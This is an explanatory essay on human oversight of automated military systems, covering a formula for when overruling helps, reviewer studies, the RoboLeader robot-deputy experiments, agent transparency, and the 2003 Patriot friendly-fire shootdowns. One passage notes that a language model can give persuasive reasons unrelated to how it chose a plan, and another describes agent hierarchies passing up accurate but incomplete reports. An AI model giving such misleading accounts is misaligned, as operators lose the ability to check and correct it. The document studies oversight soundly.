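### The arithmetic of overruling

A simple calculation shows how the same person can improve one machine and spoil another. Let *p* be the share of decisions the machine gets right. Let *c* be the share of its errors that a human reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its right choices that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The accuracy after review is

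*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*c*.

Review helps only if the errors it removes outnumber the errors it adds, that is, if

(1 − *p*)*c* > *pf*.

Suppose, using invented values, that a soldier corrects half of the machine's errors (*c* = 0.5) and overturns one in ten of its right choices (*f* = 0.1). The results for 100 decisions would be as follows.

| Machine's accuracy | Errors corrected | Right choices overturned | Accuracy after review |
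|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 6 | 74% |
| 90% | 5 | 9 | 86% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 9.9 | 89.6% |

The soldier's skill is the same in every row. The poor machine makes 40 errors that the soldier can correct and 60 right choices that the soldier can wrongly overturn. The better one makes 10 errors and 90 right choices, so a fairly low rate of mistaken overruling does more harm than a fairly high rate of correction does good. For this soldier, the harm and the good balance when the machine is right about 83 per cent of the time. To improve a machine that is right 99 per cent of the time, a soldier who catches half of its errors would have to overturn fewer than one in 198 of its right choices.

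So giving humans more authority doesn't always increase safety. The effect depends on how good the machine is and how the human uses that authority. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) mentions the related criticism that people often build AI systems because they hope the systems will make better decisions than human experts. If an army succeeds in this, its experts will find it hard to improve on the machine's decisions.

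The arithmetic also suggests why exception did well in Florida. Suppose making soldiers act to intervene, instead of asking them each time, halves *f* to 0.05 but lowers *c* to 0.4 because they let a few more errors pass. Accuracy after review would then be 73 per cent with the 60 per cent machine and 89.5 per cent with the 90 per cent one. That is one point lower than the soldier in the table achieves with the bad machine, and three and a half points higher with the good one. This resembles what Barnes and colleagues report, a clear gain at low reliability and a minimal loss at high reliability.

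The experimenters set *p*, but a commander in the field doesn't know it and has only test results, usually from somewhere else. A brittle machine's *p* may drop from 90 to 60 per cent when it rains or when the enemy changes clothes. An arrangement that does reasonably well at both levels is therefore better than one that is ideal for a value of *p* the machine may not have.

A soldier's *c* and *f* can also change with the machine's accuracy. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which examines how to govern AI output where mistakes are costly, points out that a more accurate system makes fewer errors for people to find, and that human inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare targets. If the soldier in the example caught only three errors in ten once errors became scarce, review would lower the machine's accuracy from 90 per cent to 84 instead of 86. But a soldier who learns that a machine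 is good may stop overruling it, which would reduce *f* as well as *c*. If the soldier never overruled it, review would leave its accuracy unchanged.

### What reviewers do in recent studies

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes overseeing an AI system as signal detection, in which the overseer looks for cues that something is wrong. A poor display or too little time can make the overseer miss those cues. Several recent studies have measured something close to *c* and *f* in this sense.

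One experiment's results were close to the invented values. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the correct ratings. But they revised only 21 per cent of ratings where the AI was wrong and 17 per cent where it was right, so their revisions barely distinguished between the two. A badly rated teaching video puts nobody's life at risk, so the experts may also have had little reason to try harder.

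Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) provide much more evidence in *Beyond AI advice*, which reanalyses about 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and the detection of faked videos. The AI was right 77 per cent of the time on average. When people initially disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer in only 34 per cent of the cases where it was right and resisted it in 80 per cent of the cases where it was wrong.

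By their averages, in 100 decisions people disagreed with a correct AI about 21 times and kept their own wrong answer in about 14 of those cases. They disagreed with a mistaken AI about 13 times and kept their own answer in about 10. Human review would have removed about 10 errors and added about 14, lowering accuracy from 77 per cent to between 73 and 74. In the formula, *c* is about 0.45 and *f* about 0.18. This is a rough calculation from averages over very different tasks, and in some of the datasets people with AI advice did better than the AI alone. Still, the reviewers overturned correct choices almost twice as often as the soldier in the invented example.

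In the West Point experiment, participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9 per cent of all trials analysed, against 9.0 per cent for the public. Among only the trials where the advice was wrong, and after adjusting for differences between participants, the figures were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

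This is encouraging, although the public took part three years earlier. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but they say they haven't shown that it does.

Kahn and colleagues also probably overstate how often people rejected right advice. They report that both groups did so in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make excessive doubt a much bigger problem than excessive trust. The cadets' results cover 516 trials. With 236 cadets, five of the easier rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of getting the algorithm's advice, one would expect about 524 trials if the count included every trial with that advice, whether or not it contradicted the cadet. The count therefore seems to include cadets who had the right answer from the start and kept it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in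 a first answer.

People gave way far more easily in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments. In a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then had to recall which symbol had gone with one of the pictures, and a robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their answer in 58 per cent of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their initial accuracy was 72 per cent, and it fell to 54 per cent in those cases, little better than chance. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not model real targeting. They wanted participants to feel that the decision was grave, and reminded them that children might die.

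The contrast with West Point makes sense because the cadets had seen enough of the aircraft to work out the answer from a guide, while Holbrook's participants had a fading memory of a glimpse and felt only about 55 per cent confident before the robot spoke. Soldiers have a good reason to overrule the machine when they can see something it has missed, such as a ball rolling into the road just before a child follows it, but usually not when they are looking at the same grainy picture or have no picture at all.

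### Asking the human first

Berger and colleagues propose a way around the problem. A person and the AI judge each case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their shared answer is the decision. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie. In all ten datasets, this procedure was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points.

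A tiebreaker would suit some military decisions, such as whether a building photographed yesterday is a legitimate target. It works poorly for a moving robot with a pedestrian already crossing, because each case sent to the tiebreaker needs another soldier and more time. The tiebreaker had to step in for between 22 and 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset.

A less obvious drawback of the tiebreaker procedure is that it catches fewer of the machine's mistakes. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer only 47 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for people who saw the advice and could reject it. The procedure was still more accurate overall because the AI was usually right and tiebreakers usually confirmed its answers. A commander who mainly fears that the machine will mistake a civilian for a fighter might reasonably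 prefer to let people see the advice and reject it, despite the lower overall accuracy.

### Rules without an answer key

These calculations assume that the right answer is known. In the Florida experiments it was, because the researchers had written the rules and the cover stories. Any departure from the correct response counted as an error, even if the operator had a good military reason for it. Some of what the researchers recorded as second-guessing might have been good judgment on a real street.

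Real rules of engagement also leave gaps. They may require a soldier to avoid excessive harm to civilians without specifying how many deaths are excessive, and then there is no agreed *p* to give the machine. So the result that machines choose responses better than people applies to situations the rules already cover, which are still a large part of what a robot driving through a town has to deal with.

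The effect of the simulated stakes is harder to interpret. The cadets at West Point were working for bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of a course, and real danger could push people either way. Fear of killing someone might make operators look more carefully, or make them overrule anything that looks risky. In 1988, the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification, which was a failure of *f* with lives at stake. In the Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003, crews made the opposite error and did not correct the machine.

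A stronger objection is that the formula counts every error equally. With weapons, the human can often only refuse an attack. Suppose a machine proposes 100 attacks, of which 90 are lawful and 10 would hit civilians, and a soldier with the same *c* and *f* as before reviews them. The soldier stops five of the wrongful attacks and nine of the lawful ones. Accuracy falls from 90 to 86 per cent, but the review is still worth having if a wrongful attack is at least 1.8 times as bad as a missed lawful one, and most people would put the ratio far higher. The calculation changes if the fighters who escape go on to kill the soldiers the machine was protecting.

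This is a good argument for a human veto over force, but it doesn't apply to every decision a robot makes. The operators in Florida and the remote worker who was asked about the school bus could overrule a correct "stop" as easily as a correct "continue".

### Accurate or answerable

Many people who want a human to decide would hold that view whatever the percentages, because they want someone who can answer for a death. Berger and colleagues accept this from the start, noting that a human expert can be held accountable, unlike an algorithm. On this view, an operator who lowers a machine's accuracy from 90 to 86 per cent may still be worth having. But the army should then acknowledge that it is accepting four extra wrong decisions in every hundred for the sake of accountability, and not describe the arrangement as safer.

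Keeping a human in charge may not provide effective oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a condition called tracing, which requires a system's behaviour to lead back to a human who understood it and could influence it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements for an effective overseer: the power to change what happens, access to the relevant facts, self-control and the right intentions. An operator who presses "accept" on a suggestion they cannot check, or whose veto expires before they understand the situation, meets at most the first of these requirements.

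Management by exception can still meet these conditions if a commander has seen accurate figures for how often the robot is wrong within set limits, and agrees in advance to answer for what it does there. The operator then answers only for whether they stepped in when they had good reason to.

That is fair only if the operator has been able to learn what counts as a good reason. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training overseers on cases where the system is known to be wrong, and making sure that overriding it doesn't harm their careers. Both should raise *c*. The Florida results suggest adding cases where the robot looks wrong but is right, because a soldier trained only to catch the robot's errors will often see errors where there are none.

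## RoboLeader: a software deputy between one soldier and several robots

In 2009, researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida began work on RoboLeader, a program that would manage a team of robots for a soldier. The soldier would interact only with RoboLeader, much as a platoon commander gives orders to a few squad leaders rather than to every rifleman.

Other researchers had proposed a kind of call centre, in which each robot alerts the operator when it needs help. Jessie Chen and Michael Barnes of the Army laboratory saw two weaknesses in this. A robot has to detect that it has a problem before it can call, and the calls would multiply during combat, when the operator has least time to answer them.

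### From a blocked street to a new route

*RoboLeader* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2010) describes the first version, which ran in a simulated town. The program reads each robot's position and planned route and checks for three conditions: a hostile or blocked area (for example, two streets marked as hostile in an intelligence report), an area that has become a high priority, and a disabled robot.

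1. RoboLeader checks which robots' routes pass through those streets.
2. For each of these robots, it picks a point on the route before the hostile area and another beyond it.
3. It works out a detour between the two points, keeping close to the area so that the robot still covers most of its original route.
4. It joins the detour to the rest of the old route and draws the result on the operator's map.
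5. The operator accepts the new route with a click or drags parts of it elsewhere. The robot changes course only after that.

To plan a route, the program moves from each junction to the neighbouring one that is closest to the destination in a straight line. This method is simple and quick, but it can produce a longer route than necessary because a street that heads in the right direction may not be the shortest way there.

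Another of the researchers' reasons for asking the operator first was that people have "implicit goals" that nobody has programmed into the robots. A soldier may know, for example, that another unit is about to drive down the street RoboLeader has chosen. Asking first is management by consent, except that the operator consents to a plan for the whole team rather than to one robot's next move.

### Eight robots and one pair of eyes

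In the first experiment, 30 people each ran one mission with four robots and one with eight. They all looked through the robots' cameras for ten armed insurgents and ten roadside bombs, and six events in each mission forced a change of route. Half of the participants had RoboLeader, and the others changed the routes themselves.

Missions took 20.7 minutes on average with RoboLeader and 23.8 without it, 13 per cent less. These times leave out the minutes people spent changing routes, according to the fuller account in the Army Research Laboratory's *Autonomous Systems* (2013), which reprints two of the RoboLeader papers. The time was therefore saved while the robots were driving, probably because RoboLeader's routes were more efficient than the ones people drew. RoboLeader could also propose sending a robot that had finished early to an unsearched part of the town, which may account for some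 of the three minutes. In their 2013 overview, Barnes and colleagues describe the result as faster rerouting of up to eight robots, which these times don't measure.

RoboLeader did not help people find more targets. With four robots, they found 77 per cent using it and 75 per cent without it. With eight robots, they found 63 and 61 per cent. Participants correctly answered nearly half of the questions about the state of the mission with four robots but only about a quarter with eight, and RoboLeader made no significant difference to this either. Route changes were a small part of the job, with only six in more than 20 minutes. Most of the work was watching video, which RoboLeader did not do.

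Chen and colleagues noticed that people with RoboLeader enlarged the robots' video pictures less often, a step needed to identify a target. The researchers call this complacency. That seems harsh, since people with RoboLeader found as many targets as people without it, and in shorter missions. People who enlarged more pictures also did not find significantly more targets.

### A deputy that makes mistakes

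RoboLeader made no errors in the first experiment. The second tested four versions of it on 40 people, ten per version. Each version was right either 60 or 90 per cent of the time and was prone either to false alarms or to misses. A false alarm was a proposal to reroute a robot when nothing had happened, and a miss was a failure to propose anything after a real event. Participants had four robots and also had to watch a set of gauges and answer a recorded question every 30 seconds.

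| Version of RoboLeader | Real events per mission | Real events for which it proposed a route | Needless proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, 60% reliable | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| False alarms, 90% reliable | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Misses, 60% reliable | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Misses, 90% reliable | 10 | 8 | 0 |

Misses did more harm than false alarms, contrary to what earlier research had suggested. People with a miss-prone RoboLeader rerouted fewer of the robots that needed rerouting and found fewer insurgents. The type of error accounted for about 57 per cent of the relevant variation in the number of insurgents found, by the measure used for the belt experiment.

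Chen and Barnes attribute this to the screen layout. Every real event put a coloured square on the map and a false alarm did not, so the operator could check a proposal at a glance. In the earlier gunner experiment, the two jobs were on separate monitors, which made checking harder. A miss gave no signal, so to catch one the operator had to keep searching the map for new squares, which took attention away from the video. The results fit this explanation, because people with the miss-prone version knew more about the state of the mission even though they found fewer insurgents.

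The comparison was not quite fair, however, because people with the miss-prone versions had twice as many real events to deal with, as the table shows. Chen and Barnes point out that people who had to reroute eight robots themselves found about as many insurgents as people who had to reroute two, so the extra rerouting was probably not the cause. But both of those groups had ten events, so their results don't rule out that ten events were harder than five.

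The squares on the map were also always right, so participants could use them to catch RoboLeader's mistakes. Soldiers would seldom have such a reliable way to check, and without one a false alarm could waste much more of their time. Barnes and colleagues therefore advise designers to prefer false alarms to misses only if people can check the alarms easily and there are not too many.

This experiment reproduced half of the crossover that Chen and Terrence found among gunners. Participants with less confidence in their own attention again did worse with the miss-prone aid. When it was 60 per cent reliable, they rerouted 60 per cent of the robots that needed a new route, against 73 per cent for the more confident group. But unlike the confident gunners, the confident participants here did not ignore an aid that gave false alarms. This was presumably because checking it took so little effort,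 which is a reason to improve the display before sorting soldiers by questionnaire.

### Trapping a truck

The third experiment gave RoboLeader a harder job. An uninhabited aircraft tracked a truck moving through a town at about three miles an hour, and 28 people used four ground robots to trap the truck by blocking its road with at least two of the robots. They had 20 minutes and also had to look for insurgents. Each person tried four ways of dividing the planning.

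| Who planned | Participants who trapped the truck | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 63% | 14.2 |
| Operator chose destinations, RoboLeader chose routes | 96% | 8.9 |
| The same, with bars showing progress | 86% | 10.7 |
| RoboLeader proposed destinations and routes, with the bars | 86% | 9.7 |

All three forms of help clearly beat working alone. Barnes and colleagues also compare the 96 per cent for shared planning with the 86 per cent for full automation. They acknowledge that the difference was not statistically significant, but think it may reflect an advantage for human–machine collaboration. With 28 people, the difference is one failure against four. The fully automated version also had the progress bars, and when shared planning had them too, it reached the same 86 per cent.

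"Full automation" is also a misleading name for the last row, because RoboLeader still waited for approval and operators rejected or changed 47 per cent of its plans. The 86 per cent is therefore the success rate of people working with RoboLeader, and nobody measured how often its plans would have worked without their intervention. Operators who changed more plans did no better or worse than those who changed fewer. Chen and Barnes suspect that flaws in RoboLeader's calculations caused many of the changes.

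Participants found fewer than half of the insurgents under all four arrangements. Chen and Barnes think people kept watching the truck and judging RoboLeader's plans even when they no longer had to plan the routes themselves, which took up much of the attention that RoboLeader was supposed to free.

### Reasons in a convoy

A deputy might be easier to check if it gave its reasons. Wright, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), using a simulated convoy of the participant's own crewed vehicle, an uninhabited ground vehicle and an uninhabited aircraft. When an icon on the map showed a possible hazard ahead, such as fog, heavy traffic or an enemy threat, RoboLeader recommended another route. About two-thirds of its recommendations were correct. Messages from headquarters told participants whether the hazard was real or had cleared, which gave them the information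 they needed to reject a bad recommendation. Meanwhile, they watched the convoy's cameras for threats.

One group learned only that RoboLeader recommended a change. A second group also learned the reason, and a third learned the reason and when RoboLeader had received the information behind it.

In the first experiment, with 60 people, giving the reason reduced complacency, which Wright and colleagues measured mainly by how often people accepted a wrong recommendation. This is probably because people can check a reason against what they know. If RoboLeader recommends a detour because of fog and headquarters has just reported that the fog has lifted, they can see the contradiction. Adding the time of the report made people more complacent again and worsened their choices. In their 2017 report on autonomy, Barnes and colleagues call this extra information "superfluous", but it doesn't seem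 so, because soldiers should want to know whether a report of an ambush is ten minutes or ten hours old. However, the time alone doesn't settle whether the ambush is still there, so it gave people a new doubt they couldn't resolve.

How to fix these mistakes depends on their cause. In *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) concluded from participants' eye movements that people who got no reasons were probably complacent, while those who got the most information were more likely overwhelmed by it. A commander who saw only the accepted recommendations could not tell which problem a soldier had, and warning an overwhelmed soldier to be more vigilant would probably make things worse.

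In the second convoy experiment, the map showed hazards on the proposed route as well as on the current one. RoboLeader's explanations then had little effect on operators' complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. Wright and colleagues conclude that some of the harm from badly chosen explanations may disappear if operators know more about their surroundings. That suggests giving operators independent information about alternative routes before making RoboLeader's explanations longer.

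Supervising robots can be dull. Three of the 76 people who came for the first study fell asleep, and Wright and colleagues had to exclude them.

### What the agent is doing, why, and what it expects

The researchers had a theory about what a deputy should disclose, which they call the situation awareness-based agent transparency model. It adapts an account of situation awareness by Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands them and projects what will happen next. The model has three corresponding levels of information:

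1. what the agent is doing, meaning its goals, actions and plans
2. why it is doing it, meaning the reasoning behind the plan
3. what it expects to happen, including the chance of success and how uncertain it is

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the model with people in charge of a mixed group of uninhabited vehicles. According to Barnes and colleagues, participants dealt with 24 situations: eight with the first level of information, eight with the first two and eight with all three. Each time, the software offered two plans and recommended one. The recommended plan was right in 63 per cent of the situations, so someone who always agreed would have got that score.

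Participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations and rejected fewer right ones when they had the second level, or the second and third. In the terms of the pedestrian experiments, *c* rose and *f* fell, as they should with a good explanation. Neither workload nor response time got worse. Trust was higher when participants had all three levels.

A follow-up by Stowers and colleagues separated uncertainty from the rest of the third level. Telling people how uncertain the software was improved their choices, most clearly when they had to reject a wrong recommendation. It did not significantly raise their trust, but this is not a drawback because trust predicted performance poorly in the Florida experiments.

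The results were different for a small robot that accompanies an infantry squad. Showing the robot's reasons increased trust and showing its predictions improved situation awareness, but two experiments found no benefit from also showing its uncertainty. Barnes and colleagues leave open which settings and displays would make uncertainty information useful. One possible explanation is that an operator choosing between two plans can respond to uncertainty by taking the other plan, while a soldier glancing at a robot that is already moving has much less use for it.

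### Explanations from language models

RoboLeader could respond only to conditions that its programmers had foreseen, and getting robots to understand speech was even harder. In tests from 2014 that Barnes and colleagues cite, commercial speech software understood 70 to 80 per cent of commands to a small robot when its vocabulary was limited to the task, but only about 5 per cent when the vocabulary was much larger. Language models have removed much of that difficulty. They can take an order in ordinary words, divide it into tasks for several machines and give reasons for the plan in fluent prose.

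This makes explanations easier to produce but not necessarily more useful for catching errors. RoboLeader's reasons were short messages about the event behind its recommendation, which participants could compare with what headquarters had told them. A language model can write a convincing reason that has little to do with how it arrived at the plan. If its reasons are as convincing for bad plans as for good ones, operators may accept more of both, so *f* would fall, but so would *c*.

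One safeguard would be to have conventional software calculate the routes and use the language model only to describe them, so that the operator can compare the description with the plan on the map. In 2016, Wang and colleagues took a related approach, simulating a robot that sent text messages explaining its decisions, based on the calculations it had used to make them. Their preliminary results suggested that people made better use of even an unreliable robot when they understood the basis of its decisions.

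The convoy experiments offer a way to test newer agents. Researchers would plant wrong plans, have the language model defend them as persuasively as it can, and count how many the operators reject. They would then compare that count with the number operators reject when they see only the plan and the map. The comparison would show whether the explanation had helped, which operators' ratings of its clarity or trustworthiness would not show.

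### Agents in charge of agents

Barnes and colleagues propose extending RoboLeader into a hierarchy in which local agents run small groups of robots, supervising agents run the local agents, and a human is at the top. The network could rearrange itself if the mission changed or an agent stopped working. They think this would reduce the problem to a manageable size "without abrogating human decision authority".

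Supervising robots through software agents could greatly reduce a soldier's workload. A soldier who supervises four agents, each in charge of five robots, has 20 robots but only four plans to consider. If each of the four agents instead supervised five lower-level agents with five robots each, the soldier would have 100 robots and still only four plans to consider.

The soldier also sees less with each added layer. Suppose one of the hundred robots films a family sheltering in a courtyard. Its local agent reports a short delay in searching the block, and the agent above reports that the sector is almost on schedule. Both reports are accurate, but the soldier who approves the next phase does not know the family is there. If each layer passed on nine out of ten facts that the soldier would want to know, two layers would pass on 81 per cent and three would pass on 73 per cent.

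Armies rely on human chains of command even though these lose information too. But a sergeant who sees a family in a courtyard will usually mention it, even if ordered to report only delays. Designers of an agent hierarchy would have to specify which facts must always reach the top, and the presence of people near the robots' targets would be an obvious first choice. The RoboLeader experiments had a single layer and at most eight robots, so they provide no direct evidence that a person could supervise several layers.

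### When approval stops being a decision

RoboLeader's operators always had final approval over its plans, but that doesn't show that they assessed the plans themselves. An operator who clicked "accept" every time in the convoy would have been right about two-thirds of the time. If the deputy were right 98 per cent of the time, the same habit would produce an excellent record, and nobody could tell from the results whether the soldier had looked at the plans.

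The operators chasing the truck changed almost half of RoboLeader's plans, but those who changed more did no better, so rejecting many plans doesn't prove good judgement either.

The operator's contribution depends on the gap between *c* and *f*, here the shares of bad and good plans that the operator overrules. An operator who overrules 5 per cent of both, or 40 per cent of both, adds nothing to the choice. An army could measure the gap in training by slipping bad plans in among the good ones. It could then repeat the test with more robots, less time or another layer of agents to find where the two rates meet and approval becomes a formality.

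The rates can differ only if the operator has a source of information besides the deputy. In the experiments, that source was a square on the map or a message from headquarters.

Once approval has become a formality, asking for it more often won't help. It may be more honest to rely on prior control. A commander would set limits, such as streets the robots must not enter, and RoboLeader would change routes within those limits without permission, asking the soldier only about plans that would cross them. With fewer plans to judge, the soldier would be more likely to notice a bad one. Barnes and colleagues already accept this for routine matters such as convoy spacing. It is much harder to accept when a new route brings an armed robot within range of unidentified people.

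## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system. Its computer classifies whatever its radar tracks, and soldiers in a control station supervise the launch of interceptor missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units destroyed two friendly aircraft in less than two weeks, although soldiers had the authority to prevent both engagements. On 22 March they hit a Royal Air Force Tornado over Kuwait, killing its pilot and navigator. On 2 April they hit a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

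The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that Patriot units also engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. The panel counted a third friendly-fire incident, in which the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

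### The automatic mode

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it (management by consent). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (management by exception). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of air-defence systems, once asked an engineer at the main contractor where the automatic mode came from. The engineer said the company had adapted the logic from Safeguard, an American anti-missile system of the 1970s (Hawley, *Patriot Wars*, 2017). Safeguard's task was to meet the first wave of a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, where many more things can be mistaken for a missile.

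Early studies that Hawley worked on suggested that the automatic mode was too brittle for use against aircraft, and when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use that mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic to fire at Iraqi Scuds, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through each step of an engagement. Hawley heard several reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army came home confident in the system and then reduced the training and experience of its crews. In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper warning about the human side of automated air defence, but he failed to persuade the officials who developed the system and its training.

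### One minute over Kuwait

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq. It carried an identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder, which answers an electronic challenge with a coded reply.

1. Before the engines started, ground crew tested the transponder's encrypted mode, called Mode 4, and it worked. At some later point it probably lost power. The cockpit had no warning for certain power failures of this kind, and the navigator, who checked the switches at the proper times, found them set correctly.
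2. Back in Kuwaiti airspace, the pilot began to descend towards Ali Al Salem air base, following the published speed and height procedures.
3. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for ballistic missiles. The descending Tornado now matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's own signals. A symbol on the crew's screen showed one coming straight at them.
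4. The battery sent an IFF challenge in Mode 4 and got no reply.
5. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. They fired.
6. At 23:48 GMT, or 02:48 local time, the missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet. Neither man had tried to eject.

The crew had few ways to check the symbol. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted IFF code, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into this battery. The RAF board thought the missing codes made the accident more likely. But if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder, the aircraft would not have answered a Mode 1 challenge either.

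The crew could also have asked battalion headquarters, which had a wider view of the sky, but only by radio through a neighbouring battery. Their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The British summary describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that it was cut off from the wider network, though people were still running it.

The crew's remaining option was to wait. The RAF board concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew didn't know this, and if the symbol had been right, waiting could have killed them. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US investigators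 found no negligence and the military disciplined nobody.

The battery's mode is not entirely clear. The British account describes a crew who decided to launch, which suggests consent mode, but Hawley blames both shootdowns on the Army's reliance on automatic mode. The mode may have made little difference, because a crew with this training and this screen would probably have approved the launch under consent and allowed it under exception.

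### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second check before any Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. This safeguard failed on 2 April.

In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track on the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, the officer overseeing the engagement, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired at once. The interceptor switched on its own seeker as it approached the missile's expected position and found White's F/A-18 instead.

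US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a different account in a summary reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and decided that it and the troops it was protecting were the target. With each report the operators became "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

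The two accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire and whether the original track was the aircraft at all. The Defense Science Board describes the F/A-18 as an aircraft classified as a ballistic missile, which is closer to Central Command's version. Hawley was writing a personal history 14 years later, but he had worked on the Army's own human-factors assessment of the shootdowns. The official summary doesn't explain how trained operators could mistake a jet for a much faster missile, while in his version they never saw the jet.

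Agreement between the stations was weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose each of three stations wrongly reports a missile one time in ten. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong at once one time in a thousand. If the same interference causes the error at all three, or if the later stations rely on the first one's report, the figure could be close to one in ten. An operator who hears two other stations confirm a track needs to know what evidence they are using.

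### Sorting the causes

The RAF board listed eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, and Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament there was no single cause. But some causes would have been much easier to remove than others.

The Army had programmed the Patriot's computer with classification criteria broad enough to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Narrower criteria might have kept the missile symbol off the screen, and then the crew would not have had to decide within a minute whether to fire.

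The RAF board judged that a working transponder would certainly have prevented the engagement. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) also called electronic identification unreliable.

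IFF can confirm that an aircraft is friendly but can't identify an enemy. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war. If the transponder had failed on one sortie in a hundred, a hypothetical rate, 410 friendly flights would have given no IFF reply, compared with nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. A missing reply alone would then have indicated a broken transponder far more often than an attack. The battery's computer also considered the flight profile, which was better than relying on a missing reply alone, but its criteria for the profile were loose.

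The real totals show how a very accurate system can still do great harm. Patriot units wrongly shot down two aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one per 20,500. But they made only 11 engagements in all, so nearly one in five was against a friendly aircraft. Neither figure measures how often crews corrected the machine, since that depends on how many false tracks they declined to fire at.

Poor links to other units made the supervisors' job harder. The Defense Science Board wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", because air-defence systems did not share and match their tracks as planners assumed. These isolated crews also learned in training to trust their only source of information. The RAF board found that the crew who shot down the Tornado were fully trained, but that their training had focused on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. Hawley adds that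 Army investigators criticised Patriot training for its "rote drills".

Of the causes, the long idle watch has the weakest direct evidence. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the problem to Hawley's laboratory in 2004 as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley argues that people cannot stay alert for hours when nothing happens. But the RAF board did not list boredom or inattention among its eight factors, and the Patriot crew noticed the symbol and responded within the minute they had. They struggled to work out what was happening around them in that time. The idle hours may have contributed by leaving them without a current picture of the sky, which is how Hawley interprets Vane's "panic".

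### What final authority amounted to

The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had the right to hold their fire, but doing so would have meant disbelieving a computer they had learned to trust, with no information that contradicted it, while apparently under attack. Experiments on misuse of automation suggest that people follow bad alerts under far less pressure than this. The crew had the power to change what happened, as an effective overseer must, but lacked the information they also needed to judge when to use it.

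On 2 April, the operators may not even have had the power to stop the launch. If Hawley is right, the tactical director gave the command that released the missile without realising it, so nobody decided to fire on the false track. The procedure appeared to include two safeguards, a veto and a manual step before firing, but the system treated the manual step as consent.

Hawley writes that American air and missile defence systems had long operated under a requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. In practice, he says, officials considered this met if there was "a warm body" at the control station. He concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. That seems right for these two engagements, in which having people at the controls changed neither outcome.

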